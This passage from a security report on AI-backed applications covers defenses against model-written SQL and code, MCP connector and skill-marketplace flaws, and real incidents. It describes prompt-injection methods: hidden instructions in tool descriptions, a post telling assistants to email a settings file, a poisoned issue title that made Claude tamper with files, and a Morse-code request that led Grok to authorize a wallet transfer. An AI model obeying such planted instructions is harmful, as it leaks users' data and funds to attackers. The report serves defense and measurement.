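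The most common kind of failed repair kept the application working but left some version of the attack possible. Others stopped the attack but broke a normal feature. For example, one LlamaIndex flaw let a model create files on the server by writing a SQLite command that attached a new database. The repair agent blocked queries containing certain words, so it also rejected harmless queries about anything named "attach". LlamaIndex's maintainers instead used SQLite's built-in permission control, which blocks the action however the query is worded.

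### What each remedy stops, and what it costs

Developers have several ways to limit the damage when a model writes something harmful:

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out banned words or functions | Attacks that the developer anticipated | Other ways of writing the same command | Some harmless requests fail |
| Allow only queries that read data | Changes and deletions | Reading other people's data | The assistant can't update records |
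| Rewrite queries to cover only the user's rows | Reading other people's data | False answers from planted text | Rules for every sensitive table |
| Run code in isolation | Damage to the main server | Misuse of data and connections inside the isolated environment | Speed, server capacity and lasting changes |
| Use read-only credentials | Changes and deletions, even if the application's checks fail | Reading anything the account can read | The assistant can't update records |
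| Remove the feature | Every attack through that feature | Flaws elsewhere in the application | The feature |

The table omits instructions in the prompt because they stop only the attacks that the model happens to resist. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian got the same result with their ticket assistant's list of permitted addresses.

**Filtering** works better when it lists what is allowed instead of what is banned. Pedro and colleagues wrote a check that let through only queries that read data. The check took 0.7 milliseconds per query and blocked all four of their attacks that changed data. To protect other users' records, they automatically rewrote each query to search only the current user's rows, which took 1.87 milliseconds. Row-level security could do the same inside the database if the assistant connected with the customer's permissions instead of an administrator's.

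Neither check prevents planted text from changing an answer, because the query that retrieves the text is legitimate. To catch planted text, the researchers had a second model inspect the query results before the chatbot saw them. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious entries and flagged none of 150 harmless ones. The entries were written in advance, so the result may not hold against an attacker who adapts. This check was also by far the slowest of the defenses.

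**Isolation** usually means running the code in a container, an environment with its own files and limited access to the rest of the server. This suits tasks such as analyzing an uploaded spreadsheet, where the code needs only one file and the container can be deleted afterward, but not an assistant that updates a live database, because those changes have to last.

Shen and colleagues point out that a service with millions of users can't start a new container for every session. This matters less to a startup with a few hundred customers, which can also rent isolated environments from a cloud provider. Even so, maintainers used isolation for only two of the 221 flaws. A developer must also decide whether the container can reach the internet. If it can, hostile code can send out whatever data the container holds.

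Isolating generated code can fail too. AutoGPT, an early agent project, ran generated code in containers, and LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw in that setup. But other researchers had already found that code could escape by overwriting the file that configured the container (CVE-2023-37273). *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists configuration mistakes and features of the programming language as the usual ways code escapes.

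The two protected applications in the LLMSmith tests ran the generated code in the visitor's own browser, so an attacker could attack only their own computer. This method is slow to load the first time and supports only some Python libraries, which may explain why it was rare.

**Read-only credentials** prevent changes more dependably than a check in the application's code, because the database enforces them however the query arrives. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) notes that vulnerability databases include cases where attackers got around supposedly read-only SQL tools. A read-only account still exposes every table it can see, so the paper also recommends moving sensitive data to a database that the model cannot reach.

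**Removing the feature** is the most certain remedy, and maintainers chose it for 13 of the 221 flaws. A product often needs only part of the removed feature, which narrower tools can supply. Pedro and colleagues advise using prepared queries that accept a few details from the model, and Shen and colleagues suggest splitting a general code runner into smaller tools for collecting, processing and charting data. The bicycle shop would lose almost nothing by switching to prepared queries, because its customers ask about a few predictable things, such as orders, prices and stock.

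A startup that sells open-ended data analysis would lose most of its product if it stopped the model from writing queries and code. It is better off running generated queries through a read-only account that can see only one customer's data, and running generated code in a container that has no internet access and is deleted afterward. A misled model could still produce a wrong chart, but it could not delete the customer's records or read another customer's.

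## How safe are the plugins, connectors and skills that builders add?

The bicycle shop's developers wrote its order tool themselves, so they could check whatever the model sent it. To let the assistant track parcels or send email, they would more likely add a connector, a program written by someone else that gives the model tools. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 so that a tool written once would work with many applications.

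*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 entries in mid-2025 from public registries, the sites that list connectors. Far fewer connectors were useful. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that low-value entries inflated the listings on six marketplaces, and it analyzed 8,060 valid connectors. Unless stated otherwise, the figures in this section cover connectors written by people and by AI.

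### How a connector works, and where it can fail

Suppose the shop adds a connector for parcel tracking:

1. A developer finds the connector in a registry and adds it to the assistant's settings. A local connector runs on the developer's own machine, with that person's access to files and passwords. A remote connector runs on its author's server, and the assistant reaches it over the internet.
2. The assistant asks the connector what it offers. The connector returns a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the details it needs, such as a parcel number.
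3. The assistant copies this list into the model's prompt. A hostile author can hide instructions in a description, such as an order to read a password file before using the tool. Researchers call this tool poisoning. The customer never sees the description.
4. A customer asks where her parcel is. The model picks a tool by its description and writes out a call with the parcel number.
5. The assistant sends the call to the connector, which runs its own code. A careless author may paste the parcel number straight into a database query or a system command. If a remote connector requires no login, anyone on the internet can send it calls without using the assistant.
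6. The result returns as text and enters the prompt, so even an honest connector can open the way to indirect prompt injection. The model then answers the customer or makes another call.

The author can also change the connector after the shop has approved it. A remote connector's code can change at any time, and a local connector's code can change with an update. Researchers call a hostile change of this kind a rug pull.

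### Careless authors

Markdownify, a connector that converts web pages to plain text, had a typical flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Markdownify's tool checked only that the model had supplied an address, so an attacker could steer the model into requesting pages on the server's internal network. A contributor then added a check that blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it.

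Large companies make similar mistakes. Anthropic's own connector for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, passed input from the model to Git's command line without checking it, so an attacker could run commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic fixed this in a December 2025 version. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) lists three critical flaws in that connector.

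Researchers have used several methods to estimate how common such flaws are. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner, on open-source connectors. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, used other code analyzers and counted any match to a standard catalogue of weaknesses. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of connectors in the official MCP registry for 31 patterns, then checked a sample of the results by hand.

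For *Hunt Them All*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser had AI agents read the code and then reviewed the agents' reports themselves. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live connectors on the internet.

| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source connectors | General flaws reported by a scanner | 7.2% of connectors |
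| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python connectors | Any catalogued weakness | 86% of connectors |
| Kraishan | 14,353 connectors from the official registry | High-severity patterns | 11.1% of connectors, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI reports, sampled from a scan of about 19,000 connectors | Flaws that a person confirmed | 93 flaws, or 4.1% of the reports |
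| Padilla | 414 live connectors | Flaws confirmed by testing | 68 flaws |
| He and colleagues | CVE records through February 2026 | Flaws in MCP software | 24 flaws, 21 of them high or critical |

Static counts, which come from reading code, can cover thousands of connectors, but a suspicious pattern in the code does not prove that an attacker can exploit it. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings and judged 56% real. He judged only seven of 42 command injection findings real, so he reduced his estimate of the share of connectors with that flaw from 1.06% to 0.18%.

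The number of flaws a study finds depends as much on its definition of a flaw as on its scanner. Most of Kraishan's serious findings were connectors left open to the network, for example with the login switched off. Oliveira and Fiser did not count a missing login as a flaw, because most connectors don't have a login. They also rejected many reports in which the flaw only let an attacker do what the connector already allowed its users to do, such as change a database.

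Oliveira and Fiser estimate that the 19,000 connectors contain about 770 exploitable flaws, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They got 770 by applying their 4.1% rate to the number of connectors, but that rate is a share of reports, not connectors. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 reports they sampled from gives about 610 flaws. The number of affected connectors would be lower, since one connector can have several flaws, although the agents may also have discarded some real flaws.

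**Dynamic counts** come from testing running software. They show what an attacker can do, but they cover only connectors that outsiders can reach. Padilla found 640 live connectors in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found 68 flaws, so at most 16% of the tested connectors had a flaw that the tests detected. In one connector, a document search tool was open to SQL injection. Another would fetch any address, including an internal one where cloud servers can obtain credentials.

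That sample overrepresents poorly protected connectors, because Padilla excluded those that rejected his probes. It also includes many short-lived ones. Of 464 connectors online on July 21, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, so many were probably experiments that no customer ever used.

**CVE counts** can't give a rate, for the same reason that the count of flaws in popular agent projects can't. People who report flaws also have more reason to publish serious ones, which may partly explain why 87.5% of the 24 flaws in the dataset by He and colleagues were high or critical. Only 11 of the 24 were in connectors, while eight were in the applications that call them and five were in the toolkits developers use to build both.

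Similar sets of records can produce different counts. He and colleagues started with 119 records mentioning MCP, up to February 2026, and kept 11 flaws in connectors. Shi and colleagues started with 116 from the same month and kept 35. Both teams removed records by hand that used the abbreviation for something else, and He and colleagues also dropped records with incomplete information.

Shi and colleagues added 18 flaws from public bug reports, bringing the total to 53 flaws in 45 connectors. Command injection accounted for 27 of them. Fixes took maintainers an average of 37.3 days, and four of 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

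### Missing logins

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the connectors he tested lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to authorize a program without giving it their password. Some of these used a fixed token or an API key instead, so not all were open to everyone. In the July 21 scan, 106 of the 464 connectors (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential.

Across the 640 connectors, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no login and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run system commands. He did not run harmful commands to confirm what each could do.

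He blames the standard's history more than individual developers. Its designers first planned for local connectors, which the operating system protects from outsiders, and remote connections came later without a login requirement. A developer who follows the standard setup steps gets a remote connector with no login. Small teams that accept the defaults are therefore likely to publish open connectors without noticing.

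### Do AI-written connectors have more flaws?

Oliveira and Fiser also looked for signs that AI had written the code, such as emoji, decorative dividers and excessive error handling. They found such signs in 42.6% of the 68 connectors with confirmed flaws, and estimate that AI helped write at least 20% of all the connectors they examined.

This is weak evidence that AI-written connectors are less secure. The 20% is a deliberately low estimate, and individual signs appeared in 8% to 50% of all connectors, depending on the sign and the threshold. Larger projects also have more code in which both flaws and emoji can appear, and Kraishan found that the amount of code was one of the strongest predictors of a serious finding.

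### Safe tools that become dangerous together

A builder's connectors can expose private data even if none of them is malicious or badly written. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe a user whose assistant can search social media, read local files and send email. An attacker publishes a post telling any AI assistant that reads it to open a settings file and email the contents to the attacker. The user asks for recent posts on a topic, and the results include the attacker's post. The assistant then follows the post's instructions, using its file and email tools. If it runs tools without asking for approval, the user sees only the search results.

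To find out how many tools could play a part in such an attack, the researchers collected 1,360 connectors with 12,230 tools. A model and three reviewers first identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky from their descriptions. The researchers then ran those tools inside a real assistant, using fake secrets where possible, and confirmed 1,062 (8.7%):

- 487 could bring in text from outside.
- 406 could read private data.
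- 190 could send data out.

A few tools appear in more than one group, and two appear in all three. The confirmed tools came from 370 connectors (27.2%). Each of these connectors had at least one tool useful for an attack, but most had no flaw in the usual sense. The figure may be low, since a tool that failed to run during the test would not count. An attacker needs one tool of each type, and a builder can easily supply all three by adding a few ordinary connectors.

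Tools within a single connector can also be unsafe in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that runs system commands but rejects any containing a forbidden word, such as the command to delete files, and another tool that writes files. An attacker uses the second tool to save a script containing the forbidden command, then asks the first tool to run the script. The filter allows this because it checks only the request, which does not contain the forbidden word.

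Zha and colleagues built a program to look for such combinations in 10,121 connectors. It produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved more than one tool. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of them in an isolated environment and succeeded with 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. The final tool did not cause the damage by itself in any of those 19 cases, so a reviewer who examined each tool separately could have missed them.

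Zha and colleagues confirmed AI reports at about twenty times the rate of Oliveira and Fiser. One reason is that Zha and colleagues' program tested each of the model's proposals against the code before reporting it. They also used a looser standard, confirming a report if the predicted effect occurred, even if the attacker gained no power that the connector's users lacked.

### Hostile descriptions and silent changes

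Studies disagree on how common tool poisoning is. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues used a scanner made for MCP and reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of the connectors they studied. Kraishan found none in August 2026.

He reports zero cases across all 14,353 connectors, but his program recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. By the rule of three, zero cases in 4,238 means the true rate is probably below 0.07%. That limit applies only to obvious instructions, since his patterns would miss disguised ones.

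False alarms may explain part of the gap. Kraishan designed his patterns to ignore defensive wording that a cruder scanner could flag as an attack, such as a warning never to treat certain text as an instruction. The two studies also examined different collections, more than a year apart. The evidence suggests that openly hostile descriptions are rare in the official registry and that careless code and missing logins are much more common.

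Tool authors can also use descriptions to defend against attacks. Shi and colleagues tried 792 malicious requests on an assistant that used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with tools based on real flaws. At least one attempt succeeded for 63.9% of the requests. Adding a warning about the specific risk to each tool's description lowered this to 9.1%, and having the model also review each call lowered it to 0.13%. The flaws remained in the code, so an attacker who could call a connector directly could still exploit them. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools they examined in popular connectors had any security guidance in their main description.

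Silent changes are easier to measure because the official registry keeps old versions of each listing. Kraishan compared the 8,900 connectors with more than one version and found that 40.6% had changed at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were probably harmless, because the count includes summaries edited only to fix a typo.

The 370 connectors (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan believes most of these were routine moves, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the connector. The registry also doesn't record the tool descriptions that the model reads, so an author could add a hostile instruction to one without leaving any trace there.

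Connectors with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suspects that hasty development causes both. Half of the connectors that changed at all did so on the day they first appeared, so a builder's review can be out of date within hours. He recommends that applications remember the host and version a user approved, and alert the user if either changes.

### Custom GPTs

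A builder who can't write code can put together a similar package inside ChatGPT, called a custom GPT. It is a version of the chatbot with the builder's own instructions, reference files and tools, and OpenAI lists public ones in a store. Custom GPTs replaced ChatGPT plugins, which connected the chatbot to outside services starting in 2023. Researchers had already found weaknesses in how the chatbot called and authorized those services.

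Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the 96 top-ranked GPTs in the GPT Store. A simple request made 77 of them (80.2%) reveal their instructions, and the most effective of several more elaborate methods worked on 16 of the other 19. The researchers also obtained the details of all 40 custom tools and all 24 reference files they asked about.

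As with other copied system prompts, the builder bears most of the loss. The harm would be more serious if a small company uploaded a customer list as a reference file, because any user might be able to read the list.

The researchers also tried to make GPTs break OpenAI's rules with their built-in tools, for example by listing system files. Typing a basic request worked in 40.5% of tests, and putting the request in an uploaded document raised this to 95.4%. The GPTs' safeguards were therefore weaker against text from a file. But the researchers told each GPT to follow the instructions in the document, so the tests don't show how often a hidden instruction would mislead a GPT when an innocent user opened the file.

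### Skills

A skill is a downloadable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that adds to what an agent can do. Anthropic introduced the format in late 2025. Hostile skills are a more direct danger than hostile web pages, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A skill's scripts may also run with the agent's access to the user's files and accounts.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after the format appeared, and analyzed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates. According to a summary in *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a separate analysis in which 13.4% of 3,984 skills had a critical problem, such as malware or prompt injection.

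These rates include both careless mistakes, such as a skill that exposes its author's own API key, and attacks, such as a skill that steals the user's keys. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) separated the two on ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills used by the open-source agent OpenClaw. It analyzed all 66,157 skills in an April 2026 snapshot. An automated analysis flagged 2,473 as suspicious, and the researchers confirmed 627 of those as malicious by running them and reviewing them by hand.

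Malicious skills made up about 0.9% of the marketplace, not counting any that the automated analysis missed. A few publishers were responsible for most of them. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills could still be identified in the registry, and all 23 had a warning label. Removing a skill from the marketplace protects new users, but it may remain on the computers of people who already installed it.

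The largest known campaign on ClawHub came earlier. The security company Koi Security disclosed it on February 1, 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, investigators had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole model keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers.

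### What registries check, and whether popularity predicts safety

The official MCP registry lets anyone publish a connector. Kraishan notes that it largely lacks the protections that older software registries have added, such as signatures, proof of where a package came from and automatic malware checks. At the time of the February campaign, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. No skill marketplace tied a publisher to a verified identity, so the attackers' accounts looked like those of any new author.

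Marketplaces responded to the attacks by scanning skills automatically, but scanners differ in what they mark as dangerous. *Context Matters* reports that 46.8% of skills were marked suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The ClawHub figure is about fifty times the share that researchers confirmed as malicious there in April. A warning on nearly half of ClawHub's skills gives builders little help in choosing one.

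*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub, using three scanners. Only one scanner flagged more than 80% of the skills marked malicious, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. If a marketplace relies on a single scanner, an attacker could therefore design a skill to evade it.

Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. In Kraishan's data, the number of stars users had given a connector on GitHub had almost no correlation with its number of flaws. The rate of serious findings was lowest, at 7.5%, in the most popular tenth of connectors and highest, at 18.6%, in the second-least popular tenth, with no steady trend in between.

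Among connectors of similar size and age, those with more stars tended to have fewer serious findings. Stars are still little help to a builder, because popular connectors also tend to be larger, and all the visible features Kraishan tested, including stars, age and recent updates, explained only about 5% of the variation. The ratings on ClawHub were even less reliable because the attackers had inflated them.

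## How often have attackers used these weaknesses?

Attackers built the malicious skills on ClawHub to rob real users. Researchers found most of the other weaknesses described so far by looking for them, and a researcher's success shows only that an attack would work. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all as demonstrations. The open databases in UpGuard's scan are more worrying because strangers could have copied real data, but nobody knows how long most of them had been open or who had looked. Only an attack with a known victim shows that someone used a weakness. In most of the best-documented attacks on AI companies, the attackers did not need to mislead a language model.

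### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites, and it is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. It connects to a customer's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each company authorizes the connection once, and Drift then holds an OAuth token that gives it access without a password.

Salesloft confirmed that attackers were inside its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers.

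Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers next counted each victim's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported records in bulk. The attackers then searched these records for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Google concluded that their main aim was to collect credentials, which could give them access to other systems. The attackers also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.

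Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The number that lost data could be lower.

Salesloft announced on August 20 that it had detected a security issue in Drift, and it revoked the tokens that day. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the announcement asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Google published its warning six days later, relaying Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but withdrew that assurance on August 28.

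Drift sells an AI chatbot, but the attack did not involve a model. An ordinary contact form that stored the same tokens would have exposed the same data.

### Two attacks through LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. It often holds a company's keys to all of those models. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it twice.

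The March attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when preparing its releases. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names it as the likely source of the stolen publishing credentials. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site where developers download Python packages. The altered code searched each computer it ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

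People noticed the malware because the attackers had made a mistake. According to Trend Micro, it kept starting new copies of itself until the computer crashed. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 13 warnings from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload and counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time.

Other accounts give smaller numbers. LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes using PyPI's public data. These download counts are not counts of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times a day. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and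 Development (OECD), later estimated that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations.

One of them was Mercor, a recruiting startup that uses AI. A week after the attack, SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) listed Mercor as the first organization to publicly admit being harmed by the wider campaign. The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor confirmed the incident to The Record but did not immediately respond to questions about the group's claims.

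The second attack began with a mistake that LiteLLM had noticed and only partly corrected. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct it for the company:

1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to the company's agent platform, an experimental system in which agents proposed changes to code. The company soon removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody canceled it.
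2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. It held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all the company's code, with nothing to limit what the token could do.
3. The attacker used that token to run jobs that copied out other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On October 21, the attacker switched off the protections on the release system and pointed it at a malicious copy of the package. One stolen token started the release and another approved it.
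5. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version.

Releases normally needed approval from a device kept in the office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish fixes faster, but the attacker could have removed it anyway with the owner's token.

LiteLLM learned of the bad release about 80 minutes after it appeared and had PyPI's copy frozen within about another half hour. The attacker was most interested in keys for model providers' services. Ten days later, Neely (2026) noted in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the bad version. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the protections it added after March did not prevent the October attack.

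Neither attack required misleading a model. The agent platform mattered in October only because it stored a powerful token that anyone could access with a single leaked key.

### Attacks that misled a model

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* summarizes an attack that used prompt injection to compromise Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's developers used Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports that strangers filed on GitHub, and their setup copied each report's title into Claude's prompt. A hostile title could make Claude tamper with saved files that Cline's other automated jobs reused, and this gave the attacker credentials for publishing Cline. On February 17, 2026, the attacker used a stolen token to publish a version of Cline that also installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers.

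Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had found the flaw first and tried to report it privately. He published it on February 9 after getting no answer, and Cline removed the vulnerable setup within about half an hour. Only the stolen token still worked eight days later, when Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attacker as exploiting the flaw, so the attacker had probably taken the token earlier. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows the attacker filing test reports on January 31, before Khan published the flaw.

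StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but users could still install it for nearly eight more hours. The damage was modest. Cline told The Hacker News (2026) that it had seen no malicious behavior, and it found no evidence of stolen user data. But the attacker could have included a password-stealing program instead of OpenClaw.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to steal cryptocurrency from a wallet that Grok, the chatbot on X, controlled through an automated trading service called Bankrbot. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked its transfer functions, and then used a message in Morse code to get Grok to authorize a transfer. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked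 Crypto Wallet* (2026), the stolen tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's founder says about 80% of the money came back and the rest is in dispute, so the lasting loss may be around $30,000 to $40,000. Morse code probably helped the request pass as a harmless translation task. The permissions contributed more to the loss, because a transfer of that size needed no approval from outside the conversation.

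Criminals are trying to repeat this elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text telling visiting agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. These reports are evidence of intent but don't establish that any agent paid.

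### Why confirmed attacks are undercounted

Three of these attackers were active well before anyone noticed the attack:

| Attack | Earliest known activity | Discovery | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | March 2025 | August 20, 2025 | About five months |
| Cline | January 31, 2026 | February 17, 2026 | 17 days |
| LiteLLM, second attack | October 10, 2026 | October 21, 2026 | 11 days |

The attackers of Cline and LiteLLM were discovered because they published altered packages, which many people download and security companies inspect. If they had only copied data or run models with the stolen keys, they might have gone unnoticed for much longer. A thief who copies the bicycle shop's order table attracts even less attention, because the shop's website keeps working.

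**Missing logs** make it hard to detect such a theft later. Google could reconstruct the Drift queries because the attackers deleted their export jobs but not Salesforce's logs. A two-person company may have no similar logs, or may never read them. Most of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied leave the retrieved text out of their logs, so those logs would not help either.

Companies also have **little duty to publish** details of a breach. Breach laws such as the European Union's GDPR require a company to notify a regulator, and sometimes the people affected, when certain personal data leaks. They don't generally require a public account of how it happened, and they may not apply if a thief took only source code or a model key. A startup trying to win its first customers has an obvious reason to say no more than the law requires. In the first week of an attack campaign that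 may have reached thousands of organizations, only Mercor publicly admitted being affected.

Some victims cannot trace an attack to its cause. Suppose a Drift customer's support records contained a cloud password, and a thief used it two months later. The customer would see a login with a valid password and have little reason to suspect the chat window on its own website. LiteLLM's users face a similar problem, because many never chose to install it. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A small team could have installed the malware along with an agent framework and never seen LiteLLM's name.

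Errors also run the other way, since criminals have reasons to exaggerate. Nobody outside Mercor has confirmed the four terabytes.

### What incident databases count

Two public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, and their rules differ enough to produce different totals for the same events.

The AI Incident Database groups all reports about an event into one incident, so its five reports on Cline count as one. It files later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first instead of listing them separately. If a hundred shops lost money to the same trick on the same chatbot, the database could show one incident. Incident numbers, such as 1680, don't give a count of attacks either, because the database also includes copyright disputes and biased image generators.

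The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and uses AI to write its summaries and labels. It separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it could occur. The March attack on LiteLLM has at least three entries. One is the August entry with the estimate of 2,500 organizations. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) dates from the day of the attack, and OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) concerns Mercor.

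The monitor can also classify an exposure as an incident. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* covers the publicly accessible applications that Red Access found, and classifies them as an incident because the exposure itself violated privacy. That may be a reasonable view of harm, but anyone using the monitor to count attacks would include a case with no known attacker. Both databases also depend on someone reporting the event, so neither can correct for thefts that victims missed or kept quiet.

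### Does the usual exploitation rate apply?

Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws in software generally, a share that has changed little, according to the security firm VulnCheck. More than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, the technology site Clubic reported that month. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

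A low rate of exploitation per flaw can still add up to a worrying risk per application. The typical affected application in the audit by Deng and colleagues had six flaws. If each flaw had an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited, the application would have about an 8% chance of suffering at least one attack.

VulnCheck's 1.4% rate probably does not apply to these applications, because it mostly reflects widely installed products, which give an attacker many possible targets. A mistake in the bicycle shop's own code gives an attacker only one target. For that reason alone, the true rate for small products should be lower.

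Quickly built applications often repeat the same mistake, so an attacker could write a script like UpGuard's to try the same request on every site. If someone stole the data from every Lovable application affected by CVE-2025-48757, statistics on exploited flaws would count only one.

Attacks on custom applications are also harder to observe. Security companies learn about attacks on widely used products by watching many customers' networks and running decoy servers, but few of them watch a site with 40 customers. The rate would also miss most of the attacks described above, because the intruders used stolen or leaked credentials. For example, Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce behind the Drift thefts. The 1.4% figure is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often attackers break into small hosted products, and nobody has published a suitable rate.

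### Low risk or low visibility?

Few attacks are on record, possibly because attackers mostly ignore small applications. Many of these applications hold little of value, and attackers can reach more companies through a shared supplier, as the Drift thieves did when they reached hundreds by stealing from one. Scans have found thousands of databases open to anyone with a browser, but almost no evidence of theft. Confirmed losses from prompt injection are also rare, even though researchers have demonstrated it since 2022.

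Thefts may instead be happening without leaving any trace that outsiders can see. Researchers found those databases with simple requests, so thieves could have found them too.

Owners would notice an emptied wallet or a deleted orders table, and some would complain publicly. The scarcity of such complaints is moderate evidence that destructive attacks on small applications are uncommon. It is very weak evidence about how often attackers copy data or steal model keys, because owners may never notice.

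Researchers could use decoys to test directly how often attackers exploit these weaknesses. They could publish several hundred realistic small applications with common mistakes, such as an orders table without access rules or a chatbot that can look up anyone's order. Each would contain a planted password that raises an alarm when someone uses it. If almost none had raised an alarm after six months, the case that the risk is low would be much stronger. If most had done so within weeks, the scarcity of reported attacks would reflect a failure to detect them.

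Hosting companies could also look for past thefts. Supabase, for example, could take a random sample of the databases that UpGuard found open and check its logs for strangers who had downloaded whole tables before UpGuard's discovery. Some of those strangers would be other researchers, and old logs may no longer exist. Even so, a few hundred databases would be enough to distinguish a theft rate of 1% from one of 30%.

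## Do startups do worse than large companies, and what incentives are at work?

The evidence doesn't settle whether startups build less secure applications than large companies do. Brandel broke into seven of 16 startups' agents but ran no matching test on large companies' agents, and Deng and colleagues didn't record who owned the applications they audited. The most direct figure on young AI companies is Wiz's figure on leaked secrets.

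### Leaked secrets at leading AI companies

In its November 2025 *Exposure Report*, Wiz reported that 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent private AI companies, had leaked at least one verified secret on GitHub. The figure includes companies regardless of whether people or AI wrote their code, and it counts secrets found in code and files on GitHub, not in running products.

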